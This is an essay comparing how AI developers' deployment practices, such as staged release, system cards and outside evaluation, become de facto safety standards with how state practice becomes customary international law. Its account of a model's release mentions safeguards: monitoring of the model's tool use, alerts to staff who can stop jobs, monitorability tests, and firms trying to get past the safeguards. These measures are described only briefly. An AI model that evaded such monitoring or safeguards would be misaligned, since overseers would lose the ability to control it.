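# How deployment practices of AI developers harden into de facto safety standards

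## What does it mean for a deployment practice to become a standard?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each has settled routines for deploying a new model, including who tests it, which customers get it first, and how much the company publishes about the dangers it found. A deployment practice is anything a developer regularly does or omits when it deploys a model. It becomes a de facto standard once other people expect it and judge developers by it, even though no law or formal standard requires it. Some practices later gain legal force through courts or statutes, while others are dropped as soon as they become inconvenient.

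### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach what the company calls the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that such a model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems without human direction.

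A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or withhold a model. Developers set these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that also lay down tests and protective measures. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold called Critical. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025, nine of which had set capability thresholds. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, had introduced the idea in 2023.

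Astra's first users were OpenAI's own staff. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI encrypted the model's saved versions, monitored all of its tool-using work, and sent alerts to people who could stop a job. Before internal use, the model also had to pass tests of its alignment, roughly its tendency to stay within what people have authorised. OpenAI then restricted its deployment for a period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI paused workloads that did not meet the new rules.

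All this was company policy. OpenAI writes that its framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment", but OpenAI wrote that framework and can rewrite it. California already had a relevant law, though. S.B. 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but lets the developer choose much of what the framework says.

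Outside evaluators then tested Astra for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested its knowledge of biology and how readily it refused harmful requests. Irregular, a security laboratory, ran 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined features of the model that affect how well people can monitor its reasoning. Four private firms tried to get past its safeguards.

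California and New York let OpenAI decide whether to do any of this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state, European and industry rules, shows that both states made outside evaluation optional and require developers only to disclose whether they used it. Illinois made it compulsory in its recently approved S.B. 315. A federal executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release. So the testing of Astra was largely company practice, though the law required some disclosure about it.

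OpenAI also made the release decision internally. Staff compiled an internal Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group used it to make a recommendation, and leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI published a summary of the report but withheld details it considered unsuitable for disclosure, such as information useful to attackers.

Public access then came in steps. A limited set of organisations received Astra on the first day, and Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) identifies them as selected cybersecurity and enterprise customers. According to OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers were to follow over the coming days. The model they received would still refuse the more advanced security tasks, such as writing a working demonstration of an exploit. OpenAI planned to relax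 those refusals in the following weeks through Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI chose this sequence itself, and staged access is not among the measures that CSIS found recurring across the nine frameworks it compared.

OpenAI released the model with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. Astra's card covers topics from health advice to hacking, and OpenAI corrected or extended it on three later dates in September. At least part of the card meets a legal requirement, since it contains the disclosure about outside evaluation.

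One routine that stands out is releasing a model without outside evaluation, which most of the law permits. OpenAI did have Astra evaluated by outsiders, but released it even though the UK institute had little testing time and could not finish its tests of how far people can monitor Astra on longer, multi-step tasks. Another routine is staged access, in which a limited group gets the model first and wider access follows in steps or not at all.

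The remaining routine is to disclose capability thresholds, or limits that work like them, only in part. For a test of 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, Astra's card gives the score that counts as a warning, 31%, and explains that it comes from the results of 36 human experts. Astra scored 55.78%, so readers can see that it crossed the threshold. But on the loss of its ability to monitor what its models are doing, OpenAI writes only that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new evidence of alignment. It gives no figure for this limit and promises to share more in the coming months, so outsiders cannot tell how near Astra came to it.

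### Four degrees of hardening

The easiest way to tell how firmly a practice has set is to look at what happens when a developer departs from it.

If a developer can drop a practice and nothing happens, the practice is a habit. Anthropic's way of releasing its strongest models is an example. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how the company released a single underlying model in two forms in June 2026. Fable went to the general public with safeguards that hand some queries to a weaker model. Mythos, with some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 kept both forms, though by the release of 5.2 in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for the less restricted one. Three releases in five months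 make a pattern, but they do not show that Anthropic would owe anyone an explanation if it dropped the pattern next time.

OpenAI's phased start may be even weaker. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that Astra's successor reached ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the developer interface at the same time in November.

A practice has become a shared expectation when developers who depart from it are criticised or asked for their reasons. System cards have reached this point, or come close to it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model, with chapters on internal deployment, capabilities and safeguards much like those of the previous card. Outside reviews of system cards are stronger evidence. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at a Norwegian centre,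 compares Anthropic's card with four of its earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, without testing the models. Such an assessment makes sense only if readers may expect a certain level of reporting from a developer.

At the next degree, a court uses the practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A standard illustration from negligence law is *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), in which a tenant was injured when his glass bathtub door shattered. He offered evidence that landlords had commonly fitted safety glass in such doors for years. New York's highest court held that a jury could weigh this custom in deciding whether the landlord had been careless, if it found the custom reasonable, but that the custom was not conclusive.

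The same reasoning could apply to an AI company. Suppose an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues the model's developer, which had not allowed any outside testing. The hospital's lawyers would cite Irregular's work on Astra, and METR's testing of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic reported in September, as examples of what careful developers do. The developer's lawyers would reply that two companies' practices don't establish an industry custom, and that California's legislators deliberately left such testing optional. Both arguments are plausible, and a judge would have to decide how common a precaution must be before omitting it looks careless.

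The last degree is legal duty, where a developer that departs from the practice faces a penalty or an order. Safety frameworks went from voluntary practice to legal duty in two years. The first company published one voluntarily in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish theirs at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. In September 2025, California enacted S.B. 53, which METR quotes as requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework.

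Prior industry practice probably helped some bills become law. CSIS found that the heaviest regulatory proposals failed, while more modest bills that mirrored what the industry already did passed into law. California's S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, met strong industry resistance and was vetoed in 2024. The evidence is a correlation across a handful of bills, and modest bills would pass more easily anyway. Still, it fits the view that legislators find it easier to require what companies already do.

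Practices do not have to pass through these degrees in order. Illinois required outside evaluation while other states still treated it as optional and before it had become an established custom. A practice can also stop partway or slip back, and its parts can harden at different speeds, as when a state requires developers to say whether they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any.

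### Permission and duty

When a deployment practice hardens into a standard, it can work for or against safety. If the practice is a precaution, the standard is prescriptive, and developers have a duty to take the precaution. If the practice is to omit a precaution, the standard is permissive. Developers are then free to take the precaution or not, at the expense of people who would have liked to object to the omission.

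Release without outside evaluation could go through the same four degrees as any precaution. A developer skips outside tests because they take time. Other developers do the same, until releasing a model without them surprises nobody. A company in court then cites the general lack of outside testing as proof that it behaved as its competitors do. Finally, a legislature accepts the practice in law. Something like this last step has already happened in part. According to CSIS, California's legislators added a duty to retain an outside evaluator to S.B. 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. New York's RAISE Act initially contained a similar duty, but fierce opposition led to its removal. In both states, a developer may now release a model that no outsider has tested, so long as it discloses that fact.

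A court could still find a developer negligent for skipping a test that the statute does not require, because the lack of a requirement does not establish that skipping the test is careful. But the developer, which previously had to defend an untested release on the merits, can now also point to what the law allows and what other developers do. An industry can therefore end up with firmer standards but less safety than it had before anything was settled.

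The same act often supports both readings. Astra's staged release can be a precedent for requiring developers to release a model of Critical capability in stages. It can equally be a precedent for allowing them to sell such a model at all, to paying customers within days, if they include some safeguards and a short first phase. Which reading prevails depends on how other developers and governments interpret the release, which OpenAI does not control. Others may likewise conclude from OpenAI's unpublished Safeguards Report either that developers ought to keep information away from attackers or that they may keep their evidence private.

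A precaution may also become standard in a weak form. Developers could come to accept that they must give an outside body access to a model, but not that they must wait for it to finish. The UK institute's short time with Astra would fit such a rule. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. If the practice becomes standard before anyone has answered those questions, a developer could meet the standard with tests that reveal little, and critics would find it harder to ask for better ones.

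### The comparison with customary international law

International law offers a comparison because it contains the most developed account of how conduct becomes binding without a legislator. States hold one another to unwritten rules, such as the immunity of a serving head of state from prosecution in foreign courts. Lawyers trace these rules to custom, meaning a general practice that states accept as law. Over more than a century, judges and scholars have had to work out how much repetition is enough to create a rule, whose conduct counts, how to interpret silence, and whether a state that objected from the start is exempt. They have had to work these questions out for rules that grant freedoms as well as rules that impose duties. A company's release policy is not a source of international law, but much the same questions arise in deciding whether OpenAI's staged release of Astra in September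 2026 is a precedent or merely something the company did.

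## How does the practice of states become binding custom?

A state that relies on a customary rule must prove that states generally behave as the rule describes and that they accept this behaviour as law. Lawyers call this acceptance opinio juris. The test comes from the statute of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states.

The fullest guide to applying the test is the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The Commission, a UN body of legal experts, worked on the project for six years, and governments commented on the drafts, according to its online record, *Identification of customary international law*. In December 2018 the General Assembly took note of the conclusions and encouraged states to circulate them. The conclusions do not bind any court, but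 courts often rely on the Commission's work.

### General practice

Practice includes what states say as well as what they do. A naval patrol, a statute, a judgment of a national court and a diplomatic protest can all count. So can a conscious decision not to act. Other governments must know about the conduct, since otherwise they cannot accept or reject it.

A general practice is widespread, representative and consistent. The Commission sets no minimum number of states, because the number needed depends on how often states have occasion to apply the rule. Almost every state receives foreign diplomats, so a rule about their treatment needs practice from a great many states. Few states launch satellites, so their conduct may be enough if the rest accept it. The participating states should represent different interests or regions and include states that have had a chance to apply the rule.

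Consistent practice can include some lapses, and a state that breaks a rule but pleads an exception to it usually strengthens the rule. But if states facing the same question do markedly different things, no general practice exists. A judge also has to look at everything a state does. In a 2012 case about whether Italian courts could hear claims against Germany for wartime crimes, Italy relied on a judgment of Greece's Supreme Court that had denied Germany immunity. But another Greek court had taken the opposite view, the Greek government had refused to enforce the judgment, and the Supreme Court had later changed its position. The International Court of Justice concluded that Greek practice as a whole counted against Italy.

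There is no minimum period for a practice to become custom. The Commission observes that custom has sometimes developed rapidly in fields such as space law and the law of the sea, though some time has to pass before a general practice can exist.

### Acceptance as law

Governments routinely roll out a red carpet for visiting heads of state, but no government believes that the law requires it. The Commission therefore uses red carpets as an example of mere usage, a practice that is not law however common it is.

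Habitual permission does not create a legal right. For years Britain, and then India, let Portuguese troops and armed police cross Indian territory between Portugal's possessions. Portugal later claimed a right of passage for them, which the International Court of Justice rejected in 1960. Even if Britain and India had always given permission, Portugal had needed to ask for it, and nothing showed that either country had felt obliged to agree.

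The Commission therefore requires separate proof of acceptance. Judges cannot infer it from the practice alone, since a state may do the same thing out of courtesy, for convenience, or because a treaty requires it. A single document can still be evidence of both elements. If a national court releases a foreign minister because it believes international law makes him immune, the release is practice and the court's reasoning is evidence of opinio juris.

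The Commission remarks that practice is more likely to reflect acceptance as law when it goes against a state's clear interests or places a significant burden on it. Suppose that a government releases the foreign minister although its own voters want him tried. Legal obligation is then a stronger explanation than courtesy. The inference is not certain, because the government may fear losing a trade deal more than it fears breaking the law. But a practice that suits every state that follows it is much weaker evidence of acceptance as law.

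Judges also look for acceptance among the states that could react to a practice. In immunity cases, for example, the state whose minister is on trial must claim immunity as a right, and the state holding the trial must acknowledge a duty to grant it.

Two older cases show how easily a claimed custom can fail on this element. In August 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France argued that only the state whose flag a ship flies may prosecute over a collision on the high seas, and pointed out that other states had rarely brought such prosecutions. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the present court's predecessor, rejected the argument in 1927. The rarity of prosecutions showed at most that states had often abstained, and only abstention from a sense of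 duty would have supported a custom. The court also noted that France and Germany had each failed to protest when Italian and Belgian courts tried collision cases involving their ships, and would hardly have stayed silent if they had believed in France's rule.

The *Asylum* case of 1950 concerned what states did rather than what they refrained from doing. Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian opposition leader, had taken refuge in Colombia's embassy in Lima after a failed uprising. Colombia claimed that Latin American custom allowed it to decide alone that his offence was political and required Peru to accept that decision. Latin American governments had often granted and respected asylum, but the International Court found their practice full of contradictions and heavily influenced by political expediency. A government might let a rival leave the country to be rid of him, or because its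 own ministers might later need asylum. Colombia failed to prove, as it had to, that governments respected asylum as a legal duty.

Courts do not always apply the test this strictly. *The Practice of Customary International Law Across Various Fora* (Merkouris, Kammerhofer and Arajärvi, 2022) describes how international judges often take shortcuts. Some treat a treaty provision as good evidence of custom with little further analysis, while others cite an earlier judgment or the Commission. Sometimes a court says it has examined the practice of states but does not show the examination. No court can survey almost 200 states on every point, but these shortcuts mean that a rule can enter the law on less evidence than the Commission's test demands.

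### The continental shelf, 1945–1969

On 28 September 1945 President Harry Truman proclaimed that the United States had rights over the natural resources of its continental shelf, the shallow seabed that extends from its coast beyond its territorial waters. Jurists had various theories about who owned such resources, but there was no settled rule. Other coastal states soon issued their own proclamations. In 1958 a conference in Geneva adopted a Convention on the Continental Shelf, which recognised each coastal state's exclusive right to exploit its shelf. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969), the International Court of Justice described Truman's proclamation as the starting point of the law on the subject.

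Other coastal states could benefit by copying the United States' claim to its continental shelf. A government that protested would have been arguing against its own right to the oil and gas off its coast. Landlocked states had no shelf to lose, though they also gained nothing from the claim.

The same convention's rule on how neighbouring states should divide a shelf did not become custom. Article 6 required them to agree on a boundary. If they could not agree, and no special circumstances justified another line, they were to use the equidistance line, on which every point is equally far from both coasts. The International Law Commission had drafted this rule with considerable hesitation. In 1953 it consulted a committee of hydrographers, who considered four methods and recommended equidistance, but warned that the result might be unfair in a number of cases.

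West Germany was one of those cases. Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* explains that when a coast curves inwards, as Germany's does, the equidistance lines on either side converge near the shore. Germany would have lost access to the middle of the North Sea. Germany had signed the convention but not ratified it, so Denmark and the Netherlands argued that equidistance bound it as custom. On 20 February 1969 the International Court rejected their argument by eleven votes to six.

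Denmark and the Netherlands had cited some fifteen boundaries based on equidistance. The Court found several reasons to discount them:

- More than half of the states concerned had joined the convention or soon would, so they were presumably just applying the treaty.
- There was no evidence that the others felt obliged to use equidistance, which is also a convenient way to draw a line.
- Almost all the boundaries ran between coasts that face each other, where a middle line divides the seabed evenly. Germany's coast lies beside those of its neighbours.

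The wording of Article 6 was a further difficulty. It put agreement first and left the meaning of "special circumstances" unsettled. States could also opt out of parts of the rule when they joined the convention, though not out of the articles on the basic right to the shelf. The convention had been in force for less than five years, but the Court did not think that this alone prevented the rule from becoming custom. A rule could form in a short time if practice was "both extensive and virtually uniform", included the states whose interests were specially affected, and showed that states recognised a legal obligation.

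Judge Manfred Lachs, dissenting, thought the Court had undercounted the support for equidistance. The convention had only 39 parties, but 26 states were landlocked and another 44 had become independent after it opened for signature. The parties included most of the states actively exploring their continental shelves. Other countries had written equidistance into their laws and agreements without joining.

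Lachs and the majority disagreed partly about the burden of proof. Lachs would have treated a general practice as evidence that states accepted it as law, unless the other side showed otherwise. The majority required Denmark and the Netherlands to prove acceptance separately, and the Commission later took the majority's view. Under Lachs's approach, many more practices would become law, including some that states had adopted only because they were useful.

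### How can states feel bound before the rule exists?

The majority's approach leads to what Merkouris and colleagues describe as one of the old riddles of customary law. A new custom requires states to act from a sense of legal obligation, but the obligation does not exist until they have acted. Either the first states to follow the rule are mistaken about the law, or they are following it for non-legal reasons, in which case their conduct does not seem to count toward the custom.

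Lachs answered that motives change as a practice spreads. The first states may adopt a rule because it is useful, expecting others to copy them or at least not to object. Some join because they expect the rule to become law, and later ones because they believe it already is. He wrote that it would be a fiction to insist that even the states that start a practice feel legally bound by it. This describes the history of the continental shelf well, but it is less clear about when the belief becomes true, because the first government to believe the rule was already law would have been wrong.

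The Commission's definition offers another solution, at least for some rules. Opinio juris can be a sense of legal right as well as of obligation, and it must exist among the states that could react. Truman could claim a right without feeling bound by anything, and other governments accepted his claim by making the same one. But this works less well for a duty, since some state has to be the first to feel obliged.

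The Commission largely avoids the puzzle by asking how to identify a custom, and does not deal systematically with how one emerges. A judge can ask whether states accepted the rule by the date of the dispute without deciding what the first states to follow it believed. That is enough to settle a case, but it does not explain how the rule arose.

### Satellites over foreign territory, after 1957

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, and no treaty stated how high that airspace went. A government could have argued that Sputnik was trespassing, but the United States had good reason not to, because it would launch its own first satellite less than four months later.

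In his North Sea dissent, Lachs used this history to show how quickly custom can form. The launching states did not ask permission to pass over other countries, and those countries did not protest. As a result, he wrote, freedom of movement in outer space became law within a remarkably short time. In December 1963 the General Assembly unanimously declared that all states were free to explore and use outer space, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 confirmed this freedom.

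Lachs discusses the example only briefly and does not examine why governments kept quiet. Some may have thought overflight lawful. Others could do nothing about a satellite, or hoped to launch one themselves. Their silence is still better evidence of acceptance than the abstention in the *Lotus* case, because everybody knew about Sputnik and a state that considered its overflight a trespass had an obvious reason to complain. States then made their acceptance explicit in the 1963 declaration.

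The speed of these events led the international lawyer Bin Cheng to propose a more radical theory in 1965. Writing about the General Assembly's resolutions on outer space, he argued that custom requires only opinio juris, and that practice is merely evidence of it. If states agree on what the law is, a rule can therefore arise at once, as "instant" custom. The theory would remove the circularity problem, since states would not need to act on a rule before it existed. It would also suit new technologies that only a few states can use.

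The Commission rejects the idea outright: "there is no such thing as 'instant custom'." It regards a belief about the law without any practice as mere aspiration, and holds that a resolution of an international organisation cannot by itself create a customary rule. One reason to agree is that a government gives up very little by voting for a resolution. The history of satellites can also be explained without Cheng's theory. By the end of 1963 the two superpowers had been launching satellites in full view of other states for six years, which is a short practice but still counts as one.

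### The non-use of nuclear weapons

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of such weapons. The request resulted from a campaign by groups of doctors, lawyers and peace activists, according to *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026), written by a participant.

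Opponents of nuclear weapons argued that almost fifty years of non-use had created a customary ban. They also cited a 1961 General Assembly resolution that declared the use of nuclear weapons unlawful, and similar resolutions the Assembly had passed ever since. The nuclear powers and their allies denied that any ban existed. They relied on deterrence, which depends on a credible readiness to use the weapons, and said they had not used them because the circumstances that might justify it had not arisen.

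In its opinion of 8 July 1996, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), which the UN has summarised, the International Court of Justice declined to find a customary ban on nuclear weapons. States were "profoundly divided" over whether non-use expressed a legal conviction, so the Court could not conclude that it did. The yearly resolutions showed that a very large part of the world wanted a ban, but they asked states to negotiate a convention that would create one. The judges thought an opinio juris was beginning to form, but that continued adherence to deterrence stood in its way. By eleven votes to three, they held that neither custom nor treaty contained a comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons as such.

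This did not amount to permission. The Court found unanimously that no rule specifically authorised nuclear weapons either. The judges split seven to seven on the next finding, which passed on the president's casting vote. It held that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that the Court could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

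Even when the nuclear powers promised in treaties not to use nuclear weapons against countries in Latin America or the South Pacific, they reserved the right to do so in certain circumstances, and the other parties did not object. The Commission notes that a state can keep its practice from counting toward custom by denying, at the time, that any rule requires it. Fifty years without using nuclear weapons therefore did less to create binding law than six years of satellite launches.

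### Freedoms and duties

The two claims that succeeded, to the continental shelf and to overflight, gave states a right or a freedom, while the two that failed, equidistance and the nuclear ban, would have imposed a duty on a state that rejected it. Four claims are too few to support a general conclusion, and states do accept burdensome customary duties, such as respecting the immunity of foreign officials. The distinction between rights and duties is also imperfect, because one state's exclusive right to its shelf obliges other states to keep out.

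There is still reason to expect freedoms to be easier to establish than duties. A state can assert a freedom by acting openly, and other states can accept it by not objecting when they have reason to. Establishing a duty requires showing that states complied because they believed the law required it, and convenience or lack of opportunity will often explain their compliance just as well. Prohibitions are especially hard to prove because, as the Commission points out, there may be little to examine except inaction, and the proof then depends on whether states regard that inaction as legally required.

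### Whose practice counts most?

The North Sea judgment said that practice must include states "whose interests are specially affected", but did not define them. The Commission says their participation must be considered when deciding whether a practice is general. These would include, for example, coastal states and states that register ships for a custom about navigation, and countries that export or receive capital for a custom about foreign investment. The Commission adds that the term does not refer to the relative power of states.

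Heller (2018), in *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom*, documents how the United States has used the doctrine of specially affected states to claim a privileged role for itself and other powerful countries. In the nuclear weapons case, the United States argued that custom could not arise over the objection of the nuclear powers, because their interests were the most specially affected. Britain made a similar argument, but also counted states that had nuclear weapons on their territory as specially affected.

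Two dissenting judges, Weeramantry and Shahabuddeen, thought that nuclear weapons specially affected every state. The full opinion of the International Court of Justice (1996) lends them some support, since it describes the weapons' destructive power as impossible to contain in space or time. But the Court did not rule on who was specially affected. Heller points out that it also did not say whether the nuclear powers could block a ban no matter how many other states supported it.

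Heller concludes that a coherent version of the doctrine of specially affected states would give states in the Global South significant power over the formation of custom. For example, in a study of the customary laws of war, the International Committee of the Red Cross counted states whose populations need humanitarian aid as specially affected, along with states that frequently provide it. Many poor countries qualify by that standard. The United States preferred to give more weight to countries with long experience of armed conflict, which would favour the major military powers.

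The legal scholar B. S. Chimni argues that the doctrine of specially affected states lets the Global North shape custom by declaring itself specially affected, while the practice of other states loses significance. Sulaiman (2025), in *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, accepts that powerful states have used the doctrine this way but thinks that weaker ones can reclaim it. The African Union argued in the proceedings over the Chagos Islands that former colonies were specially affected by rules on decolonisation, and Pakistan made a related argument for countries vulnerable to climate change. These are arguments by interested parties, and the International Court did not directly invoke the doctrine in its climate opinion. Sulaiman calls the change incomplete and warns that powerful states could accept the new reading without giving up much influence.

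The Commission's reading fits the North Sea judgment better than the American reading does. The Court was concerned with coastlines, and it left landlocked states out of the count because they had no interest in the convention. Power can still matter indirectly. The international lawyer Michael Akehurst, whom Heller quotes, observed that some states influence custom more than others because their practice is more frequent or better publicised. A government with a large navy and a good legal publications office will leave more evidence of its practice, even if its conduct has no greater legal weight.

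### A checklist for a claimed custom

The histories of the shelf, satellites and nuclear weapons support eight conditions:

1. Other states can see the practice. Truman issued a public proclamation, and the whole world knew about Sputnik.
2. The rule is definite. Equidistance suffered from its exceptions and from the right to opt out.
3. The precedents are comparable. Boundaries between facing coasts said little about Germany's.
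4. The states most concerned take part or accept the result, including those that bear the consequences. Germany had the most to lose from equidistance and opposed it.
5. No other motive explains the conduct equally well. States may be applying a treaty, choosing a convenient method, or waiting for an occasion that has not arisen.
6. States treat the conduct as a matter of right or duty, in what they say or in how they respond to one another. Coastal states did this when they answered Truman's claim with their own.
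7. No important group keeps denying the rule. The nuclear powers' commitment to deterrence was enough to prevent a finding of custom.
8. States have had time to react. Beyond that, the number of years matters little.

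## Does the comparison between states and AI companies hold?

The International Law Commission decided that companies cannot help to make customary law. Under its conclusion 4(3), only the practice of states and, in certain cases, of international organisations counts. Its commentary lists transnational corporations among the actors whose conduct is "neither creative nor expressive" of custom. Even if every frontier developer had outsiders test its models for the next twenty years, that alone would not create a rule of international law.

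Company conduct can still matter indirectly. The Commission accepts that private actors may prompt states to act, and that private acts can be relevant to the extent that states endorse or react to them. For example, when the UK AI Security Institute tests a model before release, the British government is acting. The Commission also counts a government's administrative guidance to the private sector as state practice. If enough governments came to insist on such tests because they believed international law required it, a customary rule could form. That rule would oblige states such as Britain to demand the tests, but it would not bind companies such as OpenAI.

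So the literal claim, that AI companies make international law, fails. The more modest structural claim is that a company's practice hardens into a standard under much the same conditions as a state's practice hardens into law: others can see it, the precedents are comparable, the parties most concerned take part, and people treat it as an obligation. The Commission did not consider this claim. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, the main scholars of how military AI shapes norms, do not apply the doctrine of custom to AI developers either, and they think it is the wrong tool even for states. The case for the structural claim depends on how well the elements of custom apply to companies and on whether company practices develop as the doctrine would predict.

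### Translating the elements

In the case of AI, developers engage in the practice, and those who can react to it include customers, governments, outside evaluators, investors and the developers' own staff. People who would suffer from a cyberattack or an engineered disease correspond to specially affected states, though most of them have no regular way to respond.

The comparison is imperfect because states usually both grant and claim the same treatment, while an AI developer's customers do not. A government that grants immunity to a foreign minister will want immunity for its own. A hospital will never release a frontier model, so it gains nothing from a lenient rule about releases. Rival developers do gain from such a rule, and may overlook a competitor's untested release because they want the same latitude. Acceptance by customers and governments is therefore better evidence of a standard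 than acceptance by other developers.

The concept of practice applies to companies more easily. Releasing a model, delaying it, publishing a system card and promising to run a test all count as practice, and so do deliberate omissions. A company that considers outside evaluation and decides against it contributes to a practice of releasing without it, but a small company that has never considered it does not. The Commission gives more weight to considered statements by senior officials than to casual remarks by junior ones, and it assesses a state's conduct as a whole. For a developer, this means comparing the chief executive's promises with what the product team ships.

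Opinio juris has no exact counterpart, because a developer can publish a system card without believing that any law requires it. The nearest equivalent is acceptance that other people are entitled to expect the practice. Evidence of this could come from several kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Suggests acceptance | Suggests none |
|---|---|---|
| Public commitments | The developer keeps its promise when this is costly | It reserves the right to drop the promise at any time |
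| Justifications for departures | It claims an exception, such as a model too weak to need testing | It denies owing anyone an explanation |
| Criticism of rivals | It objects when a competitor omits the precaution | It ignores the omission or copies it |
| Response to sanctions | It corrects its conduct after losing a contract | It disputes that anyone had grounds to complain |

Public commitments are the most plentiful of these and probably the weakest. Developers usually call them voluntary, which suggests mere usage rather than obligation. A company can freely make a promise and still feel bound by it afterwards, but the promise alone doesn't show this. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes how Google announced in 2018, after employees protested, that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Google removed the commitment in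 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. These were reasons for abandoning the rule, and a state that argued this way would weaken a custom rather than confirm it.

Excuses are more informative. If a developer releases a model without outside tests and explains that it is only a minor update, the developer concedes that a major release would need the tests. Critics can quote that explanation at the next major release.

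### Where companies differ from states

**Companies have regulators above them.** A legislature can override an industry's practice with a single vote, but states have no legislature above them. Legislators often base their rules on existing practice, though. In Wildeford's example, early airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations, and those practices later became the basis for federal regulation. On this account, voluntary adoption gives legislators evidence that a rule will be workable. Wildeford doubts there will be time for this with AI, because aviation had decades to develop its standards and AI capabilities have advanced much faster.

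Statutes relate to developers' practices much as treaties relate to custom. The International Law Commission observes that a treaty can record an existing custom, consolidate one that is still forming, or start a practice that later becomes custom. California's S.B. 53 put into law a practice of publishing safety frameworks that many leading developers already followed. Illinois's S.B. 315 could start a practice of outside evaluation that spreads to developers the law does not cover.

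A statute also makes the evidence harder to interpret, as the Convention on the Continental Shelf did for equidistance. A large developer that publishes a safety framework today may be doing so only because California law requires it. Practices that go beyond the statute's requirements, or that fall outside its reach, are now better evidence of what developers accept.

**There are very few frontier developers.** The comparison can still hold, because the Commission recognises particular customs that apply only among a limited number of states. But a practice is fragile when so few follow it. If one of almost 200 states breaks a rule, the others can treat its conduct as a breach. But if one of five leading developers stops using outside evaluators, a fifth of the group has dropped the practice, and it is hard to say whether the company has broken the standard or shown that there was none.

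**Companies can be bought or closed.** A buyer may keep a developer's models and discard its safety policies. States seldom disappear, and when they do, another state often takes over their commitments, as Russia did with many of the Soviet Union's after 1991. In defense of the comparison, people attach expectations to an activity as well as to a company, so customers who expected a system card from the old owner will probably expect one from the new owner. But the comparison doesn't account well for a developer that closes, because its precedents lapse and the staff who maintained them disperse.

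**Competition law may restrict coordination.** States can meet openly and agree on a rule. Rival companies that agreed to delay their models until outsiders had tested them might have to argue that the agreement was not a restriction on supply. Custom doesn't need an agreement, however. Each developer can decide on its own to copy a competitor's testing programme, and American courts have long held that parallel conduct does not by itself prove a conspiracy.

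Conduct that would show acceptance carries more risk under competition law than quiet imitation does. A joint promise to test, or a joint refusal to deal with a developer that does not test, looks more like collusion. Competition law could therefore leave developers free to develop a common practice but discourage them from enforcing it on one another. Governments can reduce this problem by bringing the companies together, as they did in Seoul in 2024, or by making the precaution compulsory.

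These differences weaken the structural claim as it applies to enforcement, but they do not refute it. States can protest collectively and retaliate against one another. Developers have fewer safe ways to discipline a rival, so a costly precaution probably needs support from customers, courts or regulators to last.

### The 90-day deadline for software flaws

One company policy has hardened even though no statute requires it. Project Zero, a team of Google security researchers founded in 2014, looks for flaws in widely used software, including software made by Google's competitors. When it finds one, it sends the maker a technical description and allows 90 days for a fix. Under its current policy (Project Zero 2019, last updated July 2025), Project Zero publishes the report 30 days after the fix if the maker meets the deadline, or as soon as the deadline passes if the maker misses it.

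Google was not the first to set such a deadline. When Google (2015) extended Project Zero's deadline to the rest of the company, it cited a 90-day policy at Yahoo and a 120-day policy at ZDI, a programme that buys information about flaws from researchers. Google argued that attackers invest much more in finding flaws than defenders do, so advanced attackers often already know about the flaws Google finds.

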